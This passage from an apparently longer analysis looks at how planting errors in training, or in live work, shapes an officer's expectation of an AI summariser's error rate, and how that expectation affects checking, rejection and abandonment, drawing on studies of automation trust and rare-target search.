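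The length of the course matters as well as its error rate. Two errors in ten summaries would leave the officer expecting 25%, somewhat more than after 20 errors in 100. But that expectation would fall to 5% after only 80 more summaries, because the shorter course provides less evidence to outweigh. A firm belief formed before the course would also limit its effect. If the officer arrived expecting 2%, as confidently as 100 earlier summaries would justify, the 100-summary course would raise the expectation to only 11%.

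Without full feedback, the model's expected rate can end up too high or too low. Suppose the officer catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as the *EduPanel* experts, and nobody corrects the mistakes. The officer will then object to 10.7% of summaries, nearly all of them sound. If the officer counts every objection as an error found, the expected rate will settle near 10.7%. An officer who raised no false alarms but still missed 56% of the errors would see only 0.88% of summaries as wrong, and would eventually expect fewer errors than there are. This is much like the spiral Baker described for missed signals. Summaries that the officer forwards unread should not change the expectation, although in practice hearing nothing back may well feel like evidence that those summaries were correct.

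### Recent outputs count for more

People who judge an aid do not usually learn as this model assumes. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships on a display with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed during the task without warning.

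Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to the estimates of 240 students. For each of 83% of the students, one of the models clearly fitted best. A Bayesian model of the kind above fitted best for no more than 9% of these students in any condition. That model gives old and new outputs equal weight, whereas the students reacted strongly to the aid's latest output.

The model that did best in seven of the eight conditions builds on the *delta rule*, in which each output moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what has just happened:

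new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

For an expected error rate, the outcome is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right, and α is the learning rate. The winning model has two such estimates, one slow and one fast. The person normally uses the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

The slow learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 in most conditions. The table uses only the slow estimate, with a learning rate of 0.03, for an officer who leaves the course expecting a 20.6% error rate and then gets full feedback.

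| | All outputs count equally | Recent outputs count for more (α = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries until the expected rate averages 5% | 530 | 60 |
| Summaries until the expected rate averages 3% | 1,794 | 96 |
| Expected rate after 50 correct summaries in a row | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| Expected rate after 100 correct summaries in a row | 10.4% | 1.0% |

The fall to 5% would take 182 summaries with a learning rate of 0.01 and 45 with a rate of 0.04. Either way, the distortion would shrink several times faster than under ideal learning.

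The fast estimate makes the expected error rate rise briefly after an error. In the condition where the aid was right 75% of the time throughout, the average learning rates were 0.01 and 0.44, and the threshold was 0.31. If an officer with those values expected a 5% error rate and then met an error, the expected rate would jump to 47%. After one more correct summary, it would fall back to about 6%. A survey of officers' expectations could therefore give very different results depending on whether the model had just made an error.

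These learning rates are weak evidence of how fast the officer would learn. No student saw more than 160 ships, nobody had another task, and even the best aid was wrong about 5% of the time in its most reliable phase. The aids' reliability also kept changing, so students had more reason to give weight to recent outputs than they would with a steady aid. Students differed widely too. Depending on the condition, a model with no learning at all was the best fit for between 7% and 47% of those with a clear result. Some of them may not have been trying, but an officer who really learned that little on the job could keep expecting the classroom error rate indefinitely.

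*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of the three experiments, which found that a period of low reliability had a lasting effect. In one experiment, the aid was right about 90% of the time for the first 40 ships and the last 80, but for some groups it was right much less often for the 40 in between. Students in those groups gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability even after it had recovered. This is compatible with the delta rule, under which a fifth of the distortion would remain after 80 further ships at a learning rate of 0.02, and nearly half at 0.01.

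How reliable an aid is at first may matter too. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display with an aid that improved over 300 trials. When the aid started at 50% reliability, trust fell even as the aid got better. When it started at 70%, trust grew. A course in which one summary in five is wrong is closer to the 70% case. The Marine-themed handouts, in which every document is faulty, start below even the 50% case. But trust is a broader attitude than an expected error rate, and training's effect on it does not always last. In the experiment with a week's delay between training and test, the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test.

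### Rare events learned from experience

Research on gambling gives another reason to doubt that a high expectation would govern an officer's behaviour for long. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Although the research didn't involve looking for targets or judging an aid, the choice is much like the officer's, because checking a summary also means accepting a small, certain loss to protect against a rare, larger one.

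When people chose between a certain loss and a small chance of a larger one, 64% of those who read a description of the options took the certain loss. Only 28% of those who learned about the options by drawing sample outcomes for as long as they liked did the same. People who learned from experience acted as if the rare loss were less likely than it was. Barron and Erev had found the same tendency in 2003, when people chose repeatedly and saw the result each time. Given a certain gain of $3 or an 80% chance of $4, 63% chose the gamble, compared with 20% in an earlier study that described the options.

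Hertwig and colleagues found two reasons people neglected rare events. First, people drew few samples, with a median of 15 per problem, so many saw the rare event less often than its probability would suggest, or never. All 12 people who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Second, people gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. This recency effect can make people neglect rare events even after a large sample, because a rare event has usually not happened recently.

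Hertwig and colleagues add that this can happen even to people who could state the probability correctly. An officer might therefore write "one in five" on a questionnaire and still forward summaries as if the model never failed. Hutchinson and colleagues saw a similar gap with an actual aid. After a period of low reliability, students' estimates of the aid and their willingness to accept its advice diverged. Evidence that people expect the wrong error rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they check too much.

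### What forgetting would erase

Fast forgetting would remove most of the concern about distortion, but it could also weaken the benefit of training. If officers check more because they expect errors, they will check less as that expectation fades. With a learning rate of 0.03, an officer who left the course expecting errors in 20.6% of summaries would expect them in fewer than 2% after 77 correct summaries in a row. About one officer in five would have a run that long before the first real error, and would by then expect errors less often than the model makes them.

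If training also builds a habit of checking, people could keep checking after they stop expecting frequent errors. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who kept checking after one early failure had little reason to believe the error rate was high, though the experiment was too short to show a lasting habit. An officer in the habit of opening every report before forwarding its summary would do so even without believing that one summary in five is wrong.

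## When too high an expectation does harm

An officer who believes that 20% of summaries are wrong, when the true figure is 2%, might open more of the original reports, reject summaries that merely look odd, or stop using the model and write the summaries by hand. The belief can be harmless in the first case and very harmful in the last, so whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the officer responds.

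### Checking more than the stakes justify

Checking a summary is worthwhile when

error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of a check

Suppose a thorough check takes 10 minutes, five to compare the summary with its report and five to follow up anything doubtful. It catches 90% of errors, and each missed error causes the staff 300 minutes of rework. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above 10 / (0.9 × 300), or 3.7%. If the true rate is 2%, an officer who knows this will check nothing, but one who expects 20% will check everything, spending 1,000 minutes per 100 summaries to save 540, a net loss of 460 minutes.

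If an error wastes 3,000 minutes, perhaps because a convoy has to turn round and take another route, the threshold falls to 0.37%. Both officers should then check everything, and the same 1,000 minutes of checking saves 5,400 minutes. The inflated expectation does no harm here because it leads to the same decision as the true rate.

The distortion therefore wastes time only when the threshold lies between the true rate and the expected one. With a 10-minute check and a 90% catch rate, this happens when each uncaught error would lose between 56 and 556 minutes. Below that range, checking would waste time even if one summary in five were wrong, and above it, checking is right even at a 2% error rate. The range also depends on how long a check takes. If the officer can skip the follow-up and check in five minutes, checking every summary for 300-minute errors takes 500 minutes per hundred summaries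 and saves 540, so the officer with the wrong belief comes out slightly ahead.

Expecting too many errors does harm when officers run short of time. Too much checking can waste at most 10 minutes per summary, whereas failing to check for 3,000-minute errors loses 44 minutes per summary on average, which seems to favour expecting too many errors over too few. But a hundred thorough checks take nearly 17 hours, which no officer has on a busy night. Time spent on one check is then taken from other work, and ten minutes spent on a canteen summary may mean that nobody checks the one about the bridge. Hurried checks also catch fewer errors. At the 44% catch rate of the *EduPanel* experts, the error rate above which checking for a 300-minute error is worthwhile doubles to 7.6%.

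### Rejecting summaries that look wrong

An officer short of time may judge a summary by how it reads and reject it without opening the report. What matters then is the officer's criterion. The rule given earlier treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a fuller version includes their costs:

*c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error) ]

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *d′* is sensitivity and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher *p* or a more harmful missed error lowers the criterion, so the officer objects more readily.

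The table applies the formula to an officer with a sensitivity of 2, well above the *EduPanel* experts' 1.13. The officer reads 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are wrong.

| Expected error rate | Cost of a missed error, compared with a false rejection | Errors caught, out of 20 | Good summaries rejected, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | The same | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | The same | 12 | 44 |
| 2% | 12.25 times as much | 12 | 44 |
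| 20% | 12.25 times as much | 19 | 323 |

The officer who expects 20% makes nearly three times as many mistakes in total as the officer who expects 2%. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, catching nine more errors does not make up for rejecting 42 or 43 more good summaries.

The second and third rows are identical because a tenfold overestimate of the error rate happens to lower the criterion exactly as much as a 12.25-fold difference in costs. If missing an error really is that much worse than rejecting a good summary, an officer who ignores the stakes but expects too many errors will behave just like one who gets both right. Relying on this is risky, because an officer who expects 20% and also takes the stakes into account will reject a third of the good summaries, at about two and a half times the total cost of the best criterion. A course that teaches officers that errors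 are both common and serious could have this effect.

Suspicion does much less damage if the officer opens the report whenever a summary looks wrong, instead of rejecting the summary outright. With the criterion in the second row, the officer would check 57 summaries out of 1,000. If each check takes 10 minutes and has a 90% chance of catching an error that would lose 300 minutes, the checks take about 570 minutes and save about 3,350. With the stricter criterion in the first row, the officer would make only five checks and save about 930 minutes. An inflated expectation that wastes time when the officer checks everything can save time when the officer checks selectively. However, a sensitivity of 2 may be too high to expect from reading the summary alone, since a false claim that a bridge is open can read as smoothly as a true one.

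People who distrust an aid appear to reject more of its good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. The doctors first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust. When the AI was right and the doctor had initially disagreed, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. This pattern would be expected if trust changes people's criterion. But Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign trust at random, so doctors who trusted the AI less may have differed in other ways, such as being surer of their own diagnoses.

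People also reject a lot of good advice even when no course has made them suspicious. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups failed to follow correct algorithmic advice about 45% of the time, significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. A trainer who sees trainees reject good summaries after a course would therefore need to know how many they rejected before it.

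### False warnings and missing ones

The harm depends on the kind of error people expect as well as how often they expect it. Researchers on alarms distinguish *compliance*, acting on an alert, from *reliance*, carrying on with other work while the aid is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed alarms only reliance. For the officer, a false alarm would be a summary that warns of movement near the supply route when the report mentions none, and a miss would be a summary that omits movement the report does mention.

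Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and reporting a failure whenever it left a safe range. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were thus wrong on 40% of the 80 trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

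Students with the false-alarm aid still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but took 1.7 seconds on average to respond to them, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.9 seconds for students with no aid on the same trials. The false-alarm group was also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings. Students whose aid missed failures responded to alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but controlled the joystick less well, which suggests that they were spending attention on the gauge.

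The false-alarm group's joystick control suffered too, even when the alarm was silent. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had nothing to gain by watching the gauge during a silence. This is a fairly clear case of excessive checking, and it shows that suspicion of one function of an aid can spread to another. The Berlin experiments on missed alarms and wrong diagnoses found no such spread. The false-alarm result comes from about eight students in each group and an aid that was wrong 40% of the time, so it is weak evidence of how an officer would react to occasional false warnings.

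Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more damage than misses partly because people notice them at once, while a miss can go unnoticed. That may not be the whole explanation, since Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, cite evidence that people make less use of aids prone to false alarms even when both kinds of error are equally noticeable. In a classroom, the instructor points out every planted error, so omissions could become as memorable as false warnings.

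Trainers who plant many false warnings may teach officers to hesitate over real ones. Leaving out false warnings would avoid this, but officers would then get no practice at recognising them.

### Giving up on the model

Suppose staff who write their own summaries make a serious error in 10% of them, and the model makes one in 2%. An officer who believes the model's rate is 20% will think that working by hand halves the number of errors. It actually multiplies them by five, from 20 to 100 in every 1,000 summaries, and the staff also lose any time the model was saving them. As with checking, the mistaken belief matters only if it crosses a threshold, here the staff's own error rate, so an officer who expected 8% would keep the model.

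Even a true error rate of 20% would not necessarily justify giving up the AI summaries. If officers checked every summary and caught 90% of the errors, 2% of summaries would still be wrong, compared with 10% of those written by hand. The choice would then depend on whether writing a summary takes longer than checking one.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which people often turned down an aid that was better than they were. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten random slides, and chose whether to be scored on their own answers or the detector's. Among students who learned that the detector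 had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of the experiments said they trusted the aid less than themselves.

When a similar detector gave its verdict *before* people answered, they erred in the opposite direction. They answered wrongly on 27% of the slides the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. The order may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because one measured a single choice and the other a series of answers. But an officer normally reads the model's summary before forming a view of the report, so the officer's work is closer in that respect to the experiment that found over-reliance.

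*The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three studies that used the same kind of slides. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they were told why it might err. Explaining why the aid might err may therefore reduce the damage that planted errors do to trust.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known work on the subject, reports five studies with more than 2,000 participants in total. In the first, people used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's next ten forecasts or on their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it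 outperform them.

Participants in those studies saw the model's real forecasts, with no planted errors, so the error rate they saw in training was correct. Many still turned the model down, although it was the better forecaster. People can therefore give up on an aid without any base-rate distortion. A course that showed officers only the model's natural errors could have the same effect on those who happened to see one. For the same reason, a drop in use after a course with planted errors would not prove that the injected rate was too high.

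Later research makes it less certain that people generally treat algorithms this way. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports that most studies in which people receive advice before making a final judgement have found either no difference between human and algorithmic advice or a preference for the algorithm. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people also preferred advice from language models, following it 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

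How harshly people judge an algorithm's errors may also depend on what they are used to. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college where either an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would not graduate. On a six-point scale, people judged the algorithm's failure 0.78 points more severely than the admissions officer's when they read that officers normally did the job, but only 0.31 points more severely when they read that algorithms normally did it. So an officer in a headquarters that has relied on a model for years may be more forgiving of its errors than one who is new to it.

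In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people also avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. An officer who assumes this may think that an error seen in class will keep recurring until someone replaces the model.

### Why users who stop cannot correct their belief

An officer who checks summaries against reports keeps learning how often the model is right. Under the ideal learning described earlier, an expected error rate of 20.6% would fall below the staff's own 10% after about 135 checked summaries. If recent outputs count for more, with a learning rate of 0.03, it would take about 28. The officer may waste some hours on unnecessary checks before then, but those checks provide the evidence that lowers the expected rate.

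An officer who stops using the model sees no more summaries, so in both of those learning models the expected error rate stays at 20.6%. The officer's own work won't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't show how the model would have done. The opposite mistake is easier to discover, at least when errors have visible consequences, because someone who expects too few errors keeps using the model and will eventually run into some.

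Rejecting summaries on appearance also gives the officer evidence, but it is poorer evidence. With a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion set for an expected error rate of 20%, the officer would object to 5.7% of summaries. If the officer took every objection for a real error, the expected rate would fall towards 5.7%. The criterion would then become stricter, the officer would object to only about 1.5% of summaries, and the expected rate would fall below the true rate, so an officer who started out too suspicious could end up complacent.

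Habit may add to the problem. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated juice-pasteurising plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control, but seldom did so within a session, even after a subsystem failed. This suggests that one failure may not make people give up on automation, but also that those who have given up may not try it again soon.

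Heavy checking could lead people to abandon an aid. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), a study of sailors' work searching sonar images for threats on the seabed, points out that operators who must verify many false alerts can become overwhelmed and distrustful, and start to ignore an aid entirely. An officer who begins by opening every report might likewise decide after a week that the model saves no time and stop using it, in which case an overly high expectation of error would no longer correct itself.

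Officers rarely abandon a model completely, though. Their colleagues may still use it and mention that it works well, or a commander may insist on it. An officer who stops using it for enemy positions but keeps using it for canteen stock will still see some evidence of how reliable it is, if the officer thinks the two tasks are comparable.

### Whether the training rate has made anyone too distrustful

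None of these experiments shows that a high error rate in training made people too distrustful of a better aid afterwards, though some come close. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Each participant was randomly assigned to see one, three or five errors among the ten attempts. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

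A person who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times their expected chance of success. Under that assumption, the bids imply that people expected success 54% of the time after seeing a 10% error rate, and 42% after seeing a 50% error rate. A 40-point difference in the error rate they saw changed the implied expectation by only 12 points. These estimates are rough, since people may also have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt. The experiment shows that a randomly assigned error rate affects willingness to use a tool, but not that anyone was too reluctant, because Anthis and colleagues did not compare the bids with a separate, lower error rate set for later use.

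They also found that errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. This conflicts with a study by Madhavan and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, in which an aid that failed on easy targets lost people's trust even though it performed perfectly on hard ones. So it is unclear whether planting glaring errors in training risks more distrust than planting subtle ones.

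Jones and colleagues gave groups of students different AI error rates in training and then the same error rate in the test. In one experiment, 123 students discussed science and logic questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group, and students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student and was right for about half of them. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time after a perfect record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after four errors in a row.

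The bad record made students follow the model less, but it did not make them more discerning. True arguments had a smaller advantage over false ones in changing students' confidence among those the model had misled four times than among those it had always advised correctly. Still, the experiment could not show that distrust does harm, because people lose nothing on average by ignoring advice that is right only half the time. The more telling result may be that 61% still followed a model that had been wrong every time. In a version without feedback, students did not learn to distrust the model that misled them.

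*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews two further experiments. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that a warehouse aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those who had heard 60% or 75% later underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% were more accurate. An expectation set in advance can therefore persist after people have had some experience with the aid, though in this case it came from a statement and not from planted errors. Pop and colleagues started people with an X-ray aid that was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable, then gave everyone one that was 80% reliable. The people whose aid changed adjusted their estimates, which suggests that the effect of a misleading start need not last.

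Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Merritt and colleagues that tracked how people's trust in an aid, and their sense of its reliability, changed as its real reliability changed. There was no evidence that people who adjusted more accurately performed better or caught more of the aid's failures. An officer may therefore badly misjudge the model's error rate with little effect on the work. To find out whether planted errors have done harm, a trainer would have to count rejected good summaries, hours spent checking and officers who have stopped using the model.

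## Planting errors during real work

A course with planted errors creates distortion because the officer moves from a classroom where errors are common to a job where they are rare. Trainers can avoid that change by continuing to plant errors in routine work. Suppose software plants errors in 5% of the summaries an officer reads, and the model makes errors in 2% of the rest. About 7% of the summaries then contain errors (5% plus 2% of the other 95%), so an officer who expects 7% is right. That expectation is also less likely to fade, because the officer sees an error in about one summary in 15 instead of one in 50.

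The higher expectation can help people catch real errors. The officer described earlier judged 1,000 summaries by how they read, expecting 2% to be wrong and treating a missed error as just as bad as a rejected good summary. The officer caught only three of the 20 real errors and rejected two good summaries. If the officer had expected 6.9% to be wrong, they would have caught about eight errors and rejected about ten good summaries.

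But planted errors do not make checking more valuable, because finding one saves nobody any rework. In the earlier example, checking for errors that waste 300 minutes was worthwhile only above an error rate of 3.7%. The combined rate of real and planted errors is above that threshold, but the model's own error rate is below it. An officer who goes by the combined rate will therefore waste as much time on checks as one with a distorted expectation. Planting errors in live work makes sense only where people check less than the real errors warrant. If the planting stops, the officer will overestimate the error rate by about five percentage points until the expectation fades.

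### Artificial signals in sonar

Sonar operators have much the same problem as the staff officer. They watch for weak or brief signals that seldom come, and they usually don't learn whether they missed one. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) injected artificial signals into sonar displays and gave operators feedback on their performance. In four experiments, people detected targets markedly faster with the injected signals and feedback, and the advantage generally grew with time on watch. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced system.

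People needed less evidence before reporting a target, and false alarms rose modestly. Both changes are predictable when people expect more targets. But Mackie and colleagues also found that people detected targets more efficiently and spent significantly more time looking at the display, and showed that the higher signal rate alone did not account for these benefits. They considered the extra false alarms tolerable because people detected targets so much faster. People also quickly recognised and reported most of their false alarms as mistakes. Likewise, an officer who queries an accurate summary can spend a few minutes reading the report and then withdraw the query.

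### Threat image projection at airports

Airports plant targets in live work on a far larger scale. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener might otherwise go for years without seeing one, and many countries require a system called threat image projection, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

The system projects prerecorded X-ray images of prohibited items into the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of real passengers' bags. Screeners know that the system is monitoring them, but not which bags it has chosen. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the projection, in case it also contains a real prohibited item. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand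 or test it for traces of explosive. Screeners who don't respond to a projected item within a set time see a message that they missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

The system also records each hit and miss. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied these records at one European airport, where 728 screeners had responded to almost 1.2 million projected items over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which hired testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Screeners whose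 projection scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

So the scores give some indication of how well a screener finds real items, although screeners did better on projections than in covert tests. An employer needs many planted items before relying on one person's score. At this airport, a score needed roughly 100 to reach the minimum standard of reliability, and several hundred to reach the standard that Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score has consequences for the individual. If 5% of summaries contained planted errors, an officer would have to check 2,000 summaries, which is about 167 hours' work, to encounter 100 planted errors.

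An able screener would do well on both scores, so a link between them does not show that projection improves screening. A study by Catchpole and colleagues, cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), found that detection rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed from the others in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified.

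Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it planted nothing there. An officer could make the same mistake by objecting to a summary, learning that the trainers had not altered it, and forwarding it with the model's own error uncorrected. Frequent covert tests reduce this risk at airports by reminding screeners that an item the system did not plant may be a real threat.

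### Bursts of frequent targets

Planted items can also come in short bursts. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways of reducing misses of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the design. People searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons, starting with 300 practice images, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images with feedback, and half the images in each burst contained a target.

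People did not miss a larger share of targets in the 2% images than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made them more willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were in general, because only the bursts came with feedback. Feedback on rare targets has the opposite effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who judged skin images with few melanomas and full feedback were less willing to report a melanoma in the next block.

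In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained airport screeners. The screeners searched three blocks of images with targets in 5% or less of the images, then a block with targets in 50% and feedback, then a final block in which targets were rare again. In the final block, they were still more willing to report targets than in the first three. They had also become better at telling targets from harmless items, unlike the people in the 2007 experiment but like specialists in a similar study of cervical cancer screening. Practice may explain part of the screeners' gain, since the final block came after four others.

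*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials, though the 2007 experiment averaged 100 ordinary images per burst, and performance on them held up overall. An officer takes three hours to check three dozen summaries, so if the effect wore off over a few dozen summaries too, a burst at the start of a shift would have lost most of its effect by midday.

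### Planted targets help people find similar ones

Becker and colleagues compared a single burst of extra items with planted items scattered through the work, which they call *probe trials*. They had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The students saw 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback on them. Half the students also did a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of which contained a T. The other students saw 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones, all containing a T. Both groups got feedback after each extra display.

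Both methods improved detection of the Ts in the ordinary displays by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. With scattered items, nobody has to stop real work for a long stretch, and a supervisor can see when someone's performance drops and they need a break.

In the next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all 50 planted targets were the same letter, students became better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays but no better at finding the other. They still improved somewhat at finding a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets. The lack of improvement on the unplanted letter resembles the result of the Berlin experiments, in which practice with missed alarms did not make people check diagnoses more thoroughly.

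Eye tracking helped explain the result. In a third experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common letter. They looked at no more shapes in total before deciding that a display had no target, but the share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. If reading works similarly, an officer who keeps encountering planted errors about bridges will read the passages about bridges first and may read no more of the report than before.

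It is less clear how closely the planted items must resemble the real targets. In the 2007 bursts, the planted guns and knives were different examples from the real targets, yet they still helped. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another experiment by the same group in which people looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, people watched for circles that stayed barely visible for longer than usual, and some also had the unrelated task of responding to a red circle that flashed now and then. The extra task did not reduce misses of rare targets, and it increased misses of common ones. Merely giving the officer something else to react to is therefore unlikely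 to work.

Errors in summaries vary a great deal, and an omission leaves no wording for a reader to recognise. Trainers would have to plant wrong places, wrong times, invented claims and missing warnings, each often enough to matter. Becker and colleagues describe the same difficulty in baggage screening, where threats take many forms. They suggest that varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might help people find anything in that category, but they have not tested this.

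They did test whether feedback was necessary. In their last experiment, 81 students were again shown planted targets, four fifths of them one letter, with or without feedback. Detection of the letter planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain did not differ reliably between the groups. The feedback group found more targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%, but that difference includes the comparison block, in which neither group got feedback, so some of it may reflect which students were in which group. Detection of the letter planted less often improved only in the feedback group, and the evidence for that was weak.

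Students without feedback still noticed about 70% of the planted letters, which was apparently enough for them to learn that targets had become common. A planted target cannot change people's expectations if they don't notice it, so an officer who catches only 44% of errors, as the *EduPanel* experts did, would probably need feedback on planted errors more than the students did.

### Catch trials against a second reader

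Planting errors takes time that people could spend on other precautions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tests planting against the system used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third decides if they disagree. In the alternative, only one person read each image, which freed enough time to add many images that always contained a target, known as *catch trials*. The student participants received feedback only on these added images. Real targets appeared in 4% of images, and the catch trials raised the overall rate to 44%. The students knew about the fake targets and why they were there, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

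In the first experiment, the students looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably raised the hit rate (the odds were about nine to one) and probably raised false alarms too. It was unclear whether sensitivity improved. The second experiment used blurred discs, which looked more like tumours and were harder to tell from the background. False alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two readers. The researchers advised against a clinical trial.

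With only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also did not compare catch trials with a single reader who saw none, so it cannot rule out a benefit from planting. It does suggest that false alarms depend on the material. Becker's students hardly ever mistook an L for a T, and planting gave them few extra false alarms. The *EduPanel* experts wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs without planting to encourage them, so the blurred discs are a better guide to the officer's work than the letters.

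Instead of planting errors, the officer could have a colleague check every summary again. If each caught 44% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would catch 69%. The true figure would probably be lower, because when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. A second check of 1,000 summaries would take another 83 hours. Checking 53 planted summaries, enough to make up 5% of the total, would take less than four and a half hours.

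The laboratory studies planted far more heavily than that:

| | Extra items per 100 real ones | Planted targets per real target | Share of all items with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the 2007 luggage task | 40 | 10 | 16% |
| Scattered letters in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 25% |
| Catch trials in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* | 71 | 18 | 44% |
| Officer with 5% planted errors | 5 | 3 | 7% |

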